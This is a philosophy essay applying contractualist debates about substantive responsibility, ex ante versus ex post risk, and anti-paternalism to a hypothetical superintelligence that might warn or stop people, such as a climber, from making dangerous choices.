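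Scanlon thinks that whether the woman can object depends on the position she was in before she chose to go. If the fences, guards and warnings gave her as much protection as anyone could reasonably ask for, the officials had done enough for her. He rejects the explanation many people would give, which is that she has no objection because she knew the danger and went anyway. He calls this the Forfeiture View: a person who knowingly passes up the chance to avoid a harm cannot object to suffering it. The officials may also have done enough for the man who never heard the warnings, because reaching him would have been inordinately expensive. But they left him worse off than her in one respect, since what happened to him did not depend on his response to the danger.

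The cases of two other residents support this explanation. One man hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. He never decided to take a risk, yet he seems to have no stronger an objection than the curious woman. In a similar example from Scanlon, a gym that is closing warns its members to empty their lockers by April 1. One member forgets, and the owner is permitted to give his tennis racquet to charity, because there is a limit to how much trouble the owner must take to protect it.

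The other resident is much more like the climber. She cares about an outdoor project, and the day of the excavation is perfect for it. She considers her age and health and decides that finishing the work matters more to her than avoiding the risk. Scanlon says her decision is neither foolish nor mistaken. The reason for wanting protection from one's own mistakes therefore doesn't seem to apply to her, though the harm to her lungs is the same.

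### Did the warning protect her?

Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* turns the case into a choice between policies. It calls the man who misses the warning Walker and the woman who climbs the fence Curious. The officials know that there will be one person of each kind, but not who. They can send everyone a standard warning, which will arouse Curious's interest, or spend the same money on vivid pictures of lung disease, which would keep her at home but would not reach Walker. In a separate comparison, they can cover the excavation, which makes the air less harmful and leaves Curious nothing to see, but then they cannot reach everybody.

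| Policy | What happens to Walker | What happens to Curious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inform Everyone | He stays indoors and stays healthy | She visits the site and gets severe, permanent lung disease |
| Vivid Warning | He goes out and gets severe, permanent lung disease | She stays indoors and stays healthy |
| Low Emissions | He goes out and coughs for a week | She stays indoors and stays healthy |

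Voorhoeve thinks we should prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning, because it would at least give Curious a chance to avoid the harm. He argues that Scanlon can't explain this. Nobody values the opportunity to inhale chemicals, so a warning is valuable only for making injury less likely, and the vivid warning made Curious's injury more likely. Scanlon's 1998 answer was that people in general have reason to value a warning, whatever its effect on Curious. Voorhoeve replies that officials already know how populations respond to different warnings, and rightly use this knowledge when they put pictures on cigarette packets, so they have no excuse for ignoring it here.

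The Forfeiture View gives the right answer in this first comparison, but Voorhoeve rejects it because of the second, where it would favour Inform Everyone over Low Emissions. On that view, Walker could object to his cough but Curious could not object to her ruined lungs. Voorhoeve proposes judging the position of an informed and capable person by what she could achieve through her choices, with a deduction for the danger that she will choose badly. The deduction grows with the size of the harm and with her disposition to act imprudently. If someone could not reasonably have been expected to choose otherwise, as Walker could not, we look only at what happens to him. On this proposal, preventing unavoidable harm has priority over preventing avoidable harm, but a severe enough danger that someone will choose badly can outweigh a minor harm to somebody else.

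Andrew Williams made a similar point to Voorhoeve's in *Liberty, Liability, and Contractualism* (2007), according to Chau's *Commentary on “Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice”* (2024). Zofia Stemplowska took up the dispute in *Harmful Choices* (2013). Scanlon argued in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) that Voorhoeve's example raises a problem about how contractualism takes account of risk.

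Scanlon's defence, as Stemplowska reports it in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, compares a warning to a vaccine. A vaccine that works in 95 per cent of people protects everyone who receives it, including those in whom it fails, provided that nobody could have known who they were. The officials' warning protected Curious in the same way. If they instead gave a perfect vaccine to a random 95 per cent and a placebo to the rest, they would have done nothing for the people who got the placebo, and Walker is in the same position under Vivid Warning.

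Stemplowska has three objections to comparing the warning to an imperfect vaccine. First, we can often tell in advance who will ignore a warning. Most of us, for example, know someone who will text while driving. Warning these people is like giving them a vaccine that we know won't work, or telling a two-year-old that the biscuit in the cupboard is poisoned. Second, the warning is what sent Curious to the site, so a closer comparison would be a vaccine that gives everyone immunity but drives five per cent of them to suicide. Third, before anyone receives a dose, each person has the same 95 per cent chance of protection under the imperfect vaccine as under the placebo lottery, so it is hard to see how one protects everyone better than the other.

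Scanlon's answer to the last point seems to rely on a moral difference between natural chances and chances that somebody introduces. Chau finds this difference hard to grasp, and notes that Scanlon calls it controversial. But the first objection is the most damaging if a superintelligence gives the warnings, because it would often know whom a warning will fail, and the vaccine comparison works only while nobody can know that.

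### When protection costs almost nothing

How much protection is enough depends partly on the burden it places on other people. Stemplowska points out that officials in a war-torn country might have to move the waste without any fence or warning, and Curious would still have no objection. A superintelligence, by contrast, could protect people with almost no burden on itself or anyone else.

Scanlon gives three reasons for leaving people responsible for their own safety once they have had a good opportunity to avoid danger. People want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, they don't want others to supervise them, and they don't want the burden of protecting others to exceed a certain point. A tireless protector that can keep people safe with little effort nearly eliminates the third reason but does little to weaken the other two. When the AI disables the climber's car, the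 burden falls mainly on the climber, who loses a choice and comes under supervision.

The superintelligence therefore owes people much more help of the kinds that leave their choices in place. Scanlon says that a principle is probably open to reasonable rejection if it makes people bear the consequences of choices made in very bad conditions that others could improve without great sacrifice. When improvement would burden others very little, even fairly good conditions may not be good enough. The officials had to choose between Inform Everyone and Vivid Warning only because their budget was limited. The superintelligence could find Walker on his stroll and warn him, remind the forgetful man as the trucks approached, give Curious a warning that did not tempt her, and remind Scanlon about his tennis racquet every morning until he collected it.

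For the climber, "enough" would include an explanation of the forecast that she could check against her own knowledge of snow, a suggestion of a safer week to climb, and a rescue drone if she agreed to one. Dworkin says the authorities must use a method that preserves liberty, even at great expense, and that rule is easy to follow when the method costs very little.

The climber should also have to make the decision consciously. Scanlon describes clicking "Agree" on a software licence he hasn't read, and holds that when the stakes are very high, sometimes only an explicit and conscious decision protects a person sufficiently. If the AI expected her to die, a notice on her phone that she could dismiss with a tap would not be enough.

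All this help reduces privacy, since the AI needs information about where the forgetful man is and what would tempt Curious. People's reluctance to be supervised therefore limits even mild assistance, though less than it limits force.

Suppose the AI has done all of this and the climber still goes. If she resembles the woman with the outdoor project, it is hard to say what more she could ask for, except that someone overrule a decision she made well. But some climbers who go will still be making a mistake, and they have an objection to being left to die. Voorhoeve's comparison with Low Emissions shows why we can't dismiss that objection just because they had a choice. It doesn't show that the objection outweighs the objections to stopping every climber, since protecting Curious gave Walker a cough for a week, whereas stopping every climber would keep some of them from doing what they most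 wanted to do.

Stemplowska's account would leave still more people with an objection. She assumes that outside causes determine what people do, and argues that people then lose their objection only if they risk harm with no regard for the costs they impose on others. Her example is a woman who visits the site out of curiosity and counts on free treatment afterwards. If protection and treatment cost nobody anything, people could hardly show such disregard, so almost everyone who came to harm would keep the objection. This may be too generous, because people would still have reasons not to want supervision even when it cost taxpayers nothing.

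### Is a person's own good a valid reason?

Some opponents of paternalism would not let the climber's survival count at all in favour of stopping her. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that an anti-paternalist must regard paternalistic reasons as "morally illegitimate or invalid reasons", a passage Grill (2010) analyses in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*. Unlike a weak reason, which can settle a close case, an invalid reason has no influence even when everything else balances exactly.

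Grill later described this position as a filter. The fact that restricting a person would do her good does not count as a reason to restrict her, though it may be a reason for something else, such as warning her. The filter applies to reasons, so nobody has to sort whole actions into paternalistic and non-paternalistic ones. If the AI had two grounds for disabling a car, that the driver would die and that she would hit someone, it would disregard the first and consider whether the second was enough. Grill thinks this is the best way to state principled antipaternalism, but he does not accept the doctrine.

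The contractualist test does not filter out reasons to want protection from one's own choices, since the reason not to die is as clear a generic reason as any. The Forfeiture View would filter them out, because it gives no weight to harms that people could have chosen to avoid. Scanlon's argument against that view therefore also counts against adding such a filter to the test.

However, people could have reason to adopt a rule that tells certain agents to ignore a person's good when they decide whether to restrict her. Grill mentions one possible reason, which is that officials may be bad at judging what is good for people. This reason is weak if the superintelligence is reliable. Scanlon's discussion of preferences suggests a better one. If justice required governments to raise each person's level of satisfaction, governments would always have a justification for interfering in what people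 come to want. People therefore have reason to accept a standard that ignores how satisfied they are, giving up some claims to help in exchange for security against interference. They could accept such a rule for the AI to gain the same security, which would be no less important if the AI were reliable.

A filter justified this way would apply only where people gain more from the security than they lose from having less protection. Feinberg himself ended up with a filter that was less than absolute. As Grill notes, he eventually conceded that paternalistic considerations are "always relevant", though hardly ever good reasons and perhaps never decisive.

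Grill's cases against the absolute filter show where it might need exceptions. In one, a calm, intelligent and well-informed person has made a small miscalculation and is about to cross a bridge that will collapse. The filter would require us to let her fall if her choice was voluntary enough. She has an overwhelming objection to that requirement, and an exception for her would place little burden on other people. An AI that can talk to her will need the exception only if there is no time to explain the danger or she doesn't believe the explanation.

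In another case, a woman is about to perform a stunt that endangers her and, slightly, a passer-by. Suppose we could measure the reasons, and her liberty counts for 10, the passer-by's safety for 7 and her own safety for 4. Grill thinks we should stop her, since 7 and 4 together exceed 10, but if the filter excludes her own safety, her liberty outweighs the passer-by's safety by 10 to 7. A contractualist can agree with Grill without adding up different people's reasons. Stopping the stunt makes the performer safer, which reduces her objection to being stopped from 10 to 6, and the passer-by's objection to the stunt is stronger, at 7. Her own good counts by weakening her objection, so nobody has to cite it as a reason for restricting her.

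Grill also points out that young teenagers value running their own lives too, and asks why we may weigh their good against their liberty if we may not do this to adults. A contractualist could answer that, unlike a permanent power over adults, this practice doesn't mark any group as inferior, because everyone passes through adolescence, and it ends at an age people know in advance.

His last argument is that if the filter protects only choices above a threshold of voluntariness, a tiny change in someone's state of mind can turn a clearly justified rescue into a clearly unjustified one. Feinberg required more voluntariness for riskier choices, but this jump remains wherever he puts the threshold. Grill suggests that antipaternalists should let the filter weaken gradually as choices become less voluntary. A superintelligence could apply such a scale very precisely, but the person it was judging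 could not tell where she stood on it. She therefore has reason, for the sake of security, to prefer a threshold she can recognise, even with the jump.

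## Weighing the objections under risk and foreknowledge

It is hard to weigh the climber's objection to being stopped against her objection to being left to die. It becomes easier when we consider everyone who makes a similar choice, because a rule applies to all of them. Under a rule, these people occupy four standpoints.

The AI stops some climbers who would have died. It also stops some who would have come home safely, because it is mistaken about them. Others die because the AI doesn't stop them. The rest live under the rule all their lives without the AI ever stopping them.

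The climber who dies if the AI is only allowed to warn her is the same woman it would rightly stop if it were allowed to intervene, so both objections are hers. But the climbers it wrongly stops, and most of those it never stops, are other people. They bear burdens under the rule and, as things turn out, it doesn't save them from anything. The AI has to justify its rule to them too, so the comparison is again between different people.

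### A worked example

Suppose that each harm the AI fails to prevent counts 100 against a rule, and each wrongful stop counts 5. Suppose also that 1% of the people who make a certain kind of choice are heading for the harm, and that the AI catches 90% of them but wrongly stops 10% of everyone else. The table applies these invented numbers to 100,000 such people and shows what changes if the AI wrongly stops 20% instead.

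| Standpoint | 10% wrongful stops | 20% wrongful stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rightly stopped | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly stopped | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Harmed because not stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Never stopped, and unharmed | 89,100 | 79,200 |
| Expected gain per person | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected loss per person | 0.495 | 0.99 |

Before anyone knows where she will end up, each person has a 0.9% chance that the rule will save her from a harm of 100, which is worth 0.9 to her. In the first column she also has a 9.9% chance of a wrongful stop, which costs her 0.495. The rule is a good bargain for her, even though the AI makes eleven wrongful stops for every rightful one. In the second column her expected loss is 0.99, and she would do better without the rule. The verdict changes when the AI wrongly stops about 18% of the people who are in no danger. (A rightful stop costs something too, but counting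 5 for each of those adds only 0.045 to the loss and changes neither verdict.)

This way of judging a rule is called ex ante because it is based on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Ex post contractualists consider what happens to each person in the end. Someone who dies because the AI could only warn her has an objection of 100, and someone it wrongly stops has an objection of 5. On that comparison, the rule permitting intervention beats the warnings-only rule, whether the AI wrongly stops 10%, 20% or 90% of safe people.

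### Why discount an objection by its probability?

Aaron James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents the choice between these views as a dilemma. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, contractualists will struggle to justify the risks that most public policies create. If only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits. James, Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick all defend ex ante versions of contractualism. Scanlon defended the ex post view in his 1998 book but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's argument.

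*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) rejects that argument but sets it out fairly, using Frick's own example. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children will die. Ex post contractualists compare one child's death with another's paralysed leg, and choose the safe vaccine.

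Frick considers what we would choose for a single child, Ann, if we cared only about her. If full health is worth 10 to her and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the safe vaccine gives her 8 and the risky one gives her 9.99 on average. We would choose the risky one for Ann, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for her given what we knew. The AI in the worked example could say this to a climber it stopped by mistake if it wrongly stops 10% of safe people, but not if it wrongly stops 20%.

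This justification works only for people who share the average prospects. A climber may be so skilled that she is never really in danger, even though her routes look suicidal to the AI. The rule gives her a high chance of being wrongly stopped and no protection she needs. She resembles Jeb, an Amish farmer in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jeb lives under a flight path and gets no benefit from air travel, so he can object to the risk of falling debris before anything has fallen. One reply is that a broader principle, which leaves everyone free to take reasonable risks, benefits Jeb too. Similarly, a broader rule may protect the climber when she drives or takes medicine. But it also gives the AI more occasions to stop her by mistake, so it may not be better for her.

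*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a different problem, that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If the rule was a fair bargain, a wrongly stopped climber seems to have nothing left to object to. This matters less if the AI can make up for a lost climb with almost no burden on anyone, because a rule that includes compensation then gives everyone better prospects than one that doesn't. Identifying the people entitled to compensation would be harder, because nobody sees the descent that a climber did not make. Unless someone can check the forecast, she will never learn whether the AI was right about her.

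### Problems with discounting

*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) uses a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field with one unexploded mine in it, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can clear the mine, but you will catch pneumonia if you do. The injury from the mine is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If each labourer's objection is discounted by his 1% chance of injury, it is a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay in bed. This seems wrong, because you know that one of them will suffer the full injury, and the only thing you don't know is which one.

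Scanlon originally worried that ex ante views permit rules under which most people gain and a few suffer terribly. For instance, a rule that picks a few people at random for painful medical experiments, whether they agree or not, might improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers with what he calls a decomposition test, under which people who carry out a rule in stages must be able to justify what they do at each stage to every person at that time. The experiment rule fails this test because nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling subject already on the table.

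Two cases from Frances Kamm suggest that many people's moral judgements follow this pattern. A city may let its ambulances speed if speeding saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But it seems the city may not forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a particular pedestrian in front of her, even if the delay will kill the five patients in the back.

If Frick is right about stages, the AI must be able to justify stopping the climber at the moment when it disables her car. It isn't enough that she could expect to benefit from the rule when people adopted it, because the AI now has a forecast about her in particular. If the rule closes the whole mountain every winter and the AI knows that this climber would come home safely, the AI is in the same position as the ambulance driver who can see the pedestrian. A blanket rule therefore becomes harder to justify to the people whom the AI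 knows to be safe as its forecasts improve.

### Why ex post comparisons lead to vast restrictions

Ex post contractualists avoid these problems, but they have trouble permitting any activity that will eventually kill someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who benefits from cars all his life and then dies in an accident that is nobody's fault. His objection to a rule that permits driving is stronger than anyone else's objection to doing without a car. Any large city will have someone like Bob, so on this view it seems that nobody may drive.

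The worked example leads to the same result. The AI fails to catch 100 of the people who are heading for the harm, and each of them has an objection of 100 to the rule, because a stricter one would have saved her. The strictest rule stops everybody, which gives 99,000 people an objection of 5 but nobody an objection of 100, so it wins the comparison. It would still win if only one person in a million were heading for the harm, even though the AI would stop the other 999,999 needlessly. Ex ante, the rule would then be very bad for everyone, since each person would bear a burden of about 5 for protection worth 0.0001.

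Rüger thinks ex post contractualists can consider how likely it is that anyone will die, rather than treating the expected number of deaths as a certainty. This helps in small groups but makes little difference in a large population, where at least one death is nearly certain. He notes that they could also appeal to the total loss of well-being, as Frick does in some of his own hard cases. But Rüger regards such appeals as ad hoc and doubts the value of a contractualist theory that needs them.

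Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He keeps the ex post perspective but lets people object both to what happened to them and to the risks they lived under. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the risk. If it fires, he can object to the harm as well, and the two objections add up. On this view, the wrongly stopped climber can object both to the stop and to a lifetime under the threat of one, and people the AI never stops can also object to the threat. But this doesn't help much, because living under the threat of a wrongful stop would have to be at least nineteen times as bad as the stop itself to close the gap between 5 and 100.

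### Many small stops in one life

So far each person has made one choice, but a real rule would apply to her for decades. Scanlon calls adding up the effects on a single person "intrapersonal aggregation". It is consistent with the idea that each person objects only on her own behalf, because one person suffers the total.

Suppose someone makes 200 choices of the kind the rule covers, and none of them would have led to the harm. If the AI wrongly stops 10% of safe choices, it will stop her about 20 times. Twenty stops at 5 each come to 100, so even ex post her objection is as strong as that of someone who dies. If the chances are independent, about 13% of people who make 200 such choices will never be in danger.

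Adding up can also change the ex ante verdict. If the harm is death, it can happen to a person only once, but the wrongful stops continue for as long as she lives. Over 200 choices, the rule reduces her chance of dying from about 87% to about 18%, which is worth 68 or 69 to her. The wrongful stops cost her about 90. The rule that was a good bargain for a single choice is therefore a bad one for a whole career of such choices. (This treats death as equally bad whenever it comes. If an early death is worse, the rule does better.)

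The losses from repeated stops also may not simply add up. Twenty cancelled climbs spread over forty years might be no worse than twenty bad weekends, but twenty in a row could end a mountaineering career, which is a different and greater loss. If the AI is especially likely to misjudge one kind of person, those people will suffer most of the stops, and their losses will be much greater than the average loss.

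Scanlon makes a related point about duties to rescue. A duty to pull drowning children from a pond is not very demanding for most people, but it may be for someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. Even if she must keep rescuing them, she can reasonably object if everyone else is free to ignore the problem, since they could put up a fence or hire a lifeguard. A person the AI keeps stopping has a similar objection if there are less burdensome ways to keep her safe. She can demand that the AI look for such alternatives, even if its rule is otherwise justified.

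Scanlon is also concerned with burdens that many agents place on one person. If her car, her bank and her doctor all used separate AI systems, each might stop her only once a year. Each would burden her only slightly, but she would have reason to want a limit on the total. Scanlon now thinks that in many cases of this kind the individual act is wrong because it breaks an established rule that people need. Where nobody has established such a rule, those involved should at least help establish one.

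### May different people's objections add up?

Ex post comparisons lead to such vast restrictions because they weigh one death against one wrongful stop at a time, so the number of people the AI stops makes no difference. Parfit attacks this feature of the 1998 theory in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. In one of his cases, Jack and many other people will die at 30 unless we act. We can either let Jack live to 70 or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Jack would gain 40 years from the first option, and nobody would gain more than five from the second. If we compare people one at a time, we have to give Jack his 40 years even if there are a million others. Parfit thinks this conclusion is clearly false.

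Parfit also thinks that Scanlon misdiagnosed what is wrong with utilitarianism. In another case, Jack will die at 30 and the others at 70, and we can give either Jack 40 more years or each of the others five more. It is plausible to favour Jack over quite a few other people. Parfit thinks this is because Jack would be much worse off than they are, not because we may never add their benefits together. In his view, the utilitarian's mistake is to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed. He would let people appeal to the combined losses of a group, and would give people stronger grounds for rejecting a rule the worse off they are.

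In the first column of the worked example, the wrongful stops add up to 49,500 and the harms prevented to 90,000. In the second, the wrongful stops add up to 99,000, which is more than the harms prevented. These totals give the same verdicts as the ex ante comparison because everyone has the same prospects, so each person's expected gain or loss is the total divided by 100,000. James worried that in such cases ex ante contractualism can look like a cost-benefit analysis. Parfit's extra weight for the worse off can change the verdict. If we doubled the weight of the harms because their victims are so much worse off, the rule would pass at 20% too.

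Scanlon accepts part of the criticism. In his 2025 revision, the reasons of everyone on the other side can add up against a person's objection. He compares the person objecting to a father deciding whether to stay late at work. His wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her practise, and together these requests may give him enough reason to go home.

This isn't enough when the larger group wants to reject the rule. Suppose four strangers are on one rock and three are on another, and the rule permits a rescuer to save the three. One of the four can't claim her companions' deaths as extra objections of her own. But if she rejects the rule, they live too, and this weakens the case against rejecting it. Their reasons to live counterbalance those of the three, so nothing counterbalances her own. Each of the four can therefore reject the rule on her own behalf.

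A wrongly stopped climber might argue the same way. Her objection is only 5, but if the AI wrongly stops 20% of safe people, the objections of all the others wrongly stopped could offset the reasons of everyone the rule saves. But this argument requires an exchange rate between wrongful stops and deaths, which Scanlon does not offer.

Scanlon also thinks that some reasons don't count in some decisions. In his example of the technician in pain, the viewers' enjoyment of the match may be irrelevant to whether the company should switch off the transmitter to help him, though it is relevant when the company schedules routine maintenance. Whether a lesser reason is relevant depends on the decision, how the parties are related, and how serious the loss is. Scanlon concedes that whether a reason is relevant is a broadly moral question, which makes his theory less explanatory.

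If one cancelled climb is irrelevant when somebody else's life is at stake, any number of cancelled climbs is irrelevant too, and the vast restrictions return. The loss of a career in the mountains is much harder to dismiss. Adding up the stops within each life therefore matters even to someone who accepts adding up losses across people, because stops that seem too trivial to count individually can together amount to a loss that counts.

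### Deciding with full information

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue against ex ante views in *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* (2013). Their reason is that if you know you would choose an option whatever the missing information turned out to be, you should choose it now. Ignorance can't be a good reason to do something you would reject once you learned the facts, whatever they were.

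Rüger gives an example of how this conflicts with ex ante comparisons. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of heavy glass. The heavy glass will deflect the bullets, but splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside, reducing the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist who compares people one at a time will tell you to spare her.

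Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Her life is worth 9.62 on average if the villain shoots at that box, and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante, everyone does better if you let the person in the ordinary box die. But whoever she is, you would have spared her if you had known she was there, so by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument you should spare her anyway.

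Suikkanen reports Frick's reply to arguments of this kind. Suppose a child called Clara has to choose between the two vaccines for herself. She sensibly takes the risky one, is unlucky, and has no objection to her choice. If a million children take the same vaccine, an unlucky child among them faced the same risk as Clara. It is odd that that child's objection should be stronger only because, had she been lucky, some other child would have died. The reply seems right about the vaccines, but it depends on our not knowing which children will die.

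A superintelligence will often know who is heading for harm. In the worked example, suppose it catches 99% of the people heading for the harm and wrongly stops only 1% of the rest. Each person's expected gain is 0.99 and her expected loss is about 0.05. People in danger are so rare that half of its stops are still wrongful, with 990 rightful and 990 wrongful. If it catches 99.9% and wrongly stops 0.1%, it makes 999 rightful stops and 99 wrongful ones. As its forecasts approach certainty, eventually nobody occupies the standpoint of a person wrongly stopped.

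The AI also knows much more about each person than she knew when people adopted the rule. If it forecasts with near certainty that the climber will die, her objection to being left alone is almost 100, even after we discount it by the probability of her death. If it forecasts that she will be safe, it leaves her alone. If we use the AI's information, discounting therefore barely changes any of these objections, and the ex ante comparison converges on the ex post one.

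The AI might be justified in choosing not to find out how its interventions will affect particular people. Frick allows doctors to give a vaccine without first identifying the children for whom it will fail, if the test would be very expensive. They can tell each child that there are justifiable limits on what they must spend to learn more about her case. A superintelligence usually couldn't say this, because its forecasts would take little effort. But people also have reason not to want it to study them closely, and this could justify its ignorance even when forecasting is easy.

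Foreknowledge removes another difficulty for ex ante views. In one of Frick's examples, we can rescue Jones, who is trapped in a mine, or spend the money to reduce 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and each of the others would gain only a small reduction in risk, although two of them will probably die as a result. He admits that this goes too far when there are a thousand other miners and about twenty of them will die. If the AI knew which miners would die, each of those miners would have as strong an objection as Jones, and the AI could save the greater number without abandoning contractualism.

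John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the more general conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism fits many, but perhaps not all, of our intuitions about such cases. With perfect forecasts, much of this conflict would disappear, because everyone who was going to die would be at the highest possible risk.

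### What accuracy does not remove

If the AI never stops anyone by mistake, the climbers it does stop can no longer object that they would have been safe. They can still object, just as strongly, that they lose the chance to express themselves through the climb and that the intervention marks them as people whose choice didn't count. When nobody is wrongly stopped, the two strongest objections may again belong to the same person, since the climber would lose the climb under a rule that allows intervention and her life under a rule that forbids it. The four standpoints help most with the puzzle about her when the AI makes mistakes.

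People whom the AI never stops can still object that the rule makes them less secure. Suppose this loss of security counts as 1 for each person. Each person has a 1% chance of a harm of 100, so even with perfect forecasts the rule's expected benefit to each is only 1, and the loss of security cancels it. If we instead compare outcomes, or use the AI's forecast for each person, a loss of 1 is trivial compared with a death.

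So the ex ante and ex post views can still conflict when the forecasts are perfect, if we judge prospects by what people know when they adopt the rule. They might all prefer then that the AI had no power to stop them. Years later, it would have to let one of them die and tell her that, in return, she had enjoyed a lifetime of security from interference. This justification has some force, because she really did have that security. It is weakest against a narrow rule that lets the AI intervene only to prevent near-certain death, since such a rule would take away little security. It is stronger against a rule that lets the AI correct any serious mistake.

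Contractualists already accept that objections of this sort can outweigh a larger number of injuries. In Andrew Williams's version of the hazardous-waste case, officials can either warn the public or remove the waste in secret. More people will be injured if the officials give the warning, because some will ignore it, but everyone who is injured will have had a chance to stay safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kumar thinks the officials must give the warning, because people have strong symbolic reasons not to let officials hide important information on the grounds that the public can't handle it. These reasons apply even though the officials' forecast is correct.

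However, the injured people in that case suffer lung damage, whereas the climber will die. Her objections to being stopped would have to be very strong to outweigh her death. They may be that strong if she understands the forecast and has built her life around climbs like this one, but they are much weaker if she is going because she has misread the avalanche report.

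## Rules for mistaken, impaired and pre-authorised choices

Most opponents of paternalism accept that someone may warn a climber who has misread the avalanche report, and may hold her back while doing so if she is already walking towards the slope. They usually also accept taking the car keys from a drunk friend, or keeping them from a sober friend who asked for this last week. A superintelligence could follow rules that permit the same things. But it knows more and reasons better than anyone about nearly every decision, so the words "mistaken" and "impaired", which limit these rules among humans, could apply to everyone.

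### Rule 1: warn and inform

*If the AI predicts that a person's choice will harm her, it must tell her the forecast and the grounds for it before she acts.*

Without this rule, someone dies of a danger the AI could have warned her about in one sentence, and nobody gains from its silence. Mill thought people could hardly object to such information. He defended labels on dangerous drugs because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that they are poisonous (quoted in Saunders, *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*).

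Mill's example involves a warning label on one bottle, but the AI could warn a person about everything. Suppose it sees that thirty of her choices each day will do her some harm, and each warning takes twenty seconds. That comes to ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year. Constant comments on her meals, her driving and her friends would probably burden her more than the lost time. She would also soon stop listening, so she might miss a serious warning, such as one about an avalanche. These burdens add up over her life, so the rule on warnings should cover only serious harms.

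Warnings can also be insulting. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic, if the speaker is motivated by distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in her own sphere of agency. An AI that tells the climber about a weak layer of snow need not distrust her, since it may know something she doesn't. If it repeats the warning in different words the next morning, it suggests that she failed to weigh the warning properly the first time.

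Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such persuasion. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that it can be disrespectful but holds that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. Bondy (2024) thinks that if it is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning it interferes in someone's inquiry for her own epistemic benefit. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering people reasons as an essential way of recognising their rational agency when trying to change their minds on moral matters. The AI can't avoid the problem by keeping quiet, because, as Cholbi points out, withholding information for someone's own good is also paternalistic.

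If the wrong lies in going against the climber's will, the remedy is to let her refuse. Sheintul imagines that Sam tells his colleague Amy he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book for his birthday. Amy thinks he is missing out and gives him one anyway. Sheintul thinks she wrongs him by ignoring his request. An AI that kept warning people who had asked it to stop would also be ignoring their request, with more at stake. The blog post *escaping paternalism book club part 5* lists features that Rizzo and Whitman use in their book *Escaping Paternalism* to distinguish harmless interventions from troubling ones. These include whether the person invited the intervention and whether it takes place in a competitive or a monopolistic environment. The climber could replace a nagging human guide with a quieter one, but a superintelligence might have no competitors, so she needs to be able to switch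 the warnings off.

Someone who turns off warnings when nothing is wrong may not be thinking of dangers like a collapsed bridge. The AI could ask her from time to time which dangers she still doesn't want to hear about. It would have to ask on a fixed schedule, because asking only when there was bad news would reveal that there was some.

With these changes, Rule 1 passes the test. The AI must warn people about serious dangers they probably don't know of, give each warning only once unless the facts change, and stop if they ask. Some people may still object to hearing a few unwelcome sentences a year, but their objection is much weaker than that of someone who dies because they weren't warned.

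### Rule 2: stop a factual mistake for long enough to correct it

*If a person is about to suffer grave harm because she doesn't know some fact, and nobody can tell her in time, the AI may stop her for as long as it takes to tell her. It must then let her go on.*

This is Mill's case of the unsafe bridge. Saunders stresses that Mill permits force here, not just a warning, even though the man about to cross endangers only himself.

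*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (Den Hartogh 2015) explains that the case seems so easy because the man has nothing invested in his belief that the bridge is safe. He will change his mind when he sees the evidence, and any annoyance will quickly pass. The rule takes a minute from some people who already knew about the bridge, but without it he falls because of something he would have been glad to learn. Saunders mentions that someone very averse to interference might reject even a brief interruption, though it meant falling into the river. His unusual aversion is not a generic reason, but the AI could easily honour a refusal that he registered in advance.

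The man may be ignorant through his own fault, because he walked past a warning sign without reading it. Saunders suggests that we might then treat him as if he had consented to the harm, and so leave him alone. A contractualist who rejects the Forfeiture View has no reason to be so strict, since a minute's delay is a small burden if it protects careless people from a fall.

So Rule 2 passes easily, but much depends on when the stop ends. Suppose the AI could hold the climber until she was no longer mistaken, and she hears the forecast but thinks it is wrong. The AI knows that its forecasts very rarely fail, so it would conclude that she is still mistaken about a fact and keep holding her. The stop must therefore end when the AI has told her, whether or not it has convinced her. The AI also may not hold her while it tells her everything it knows. Saunders adopts the philosopher Onora O'Neill's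 idea that an informed person has, or has access to, the information that a reasonable, prudent decision-maker would want. Giving that information takes one sentence for the bridge, but might take an hour for a forecast based on several layers of snow.

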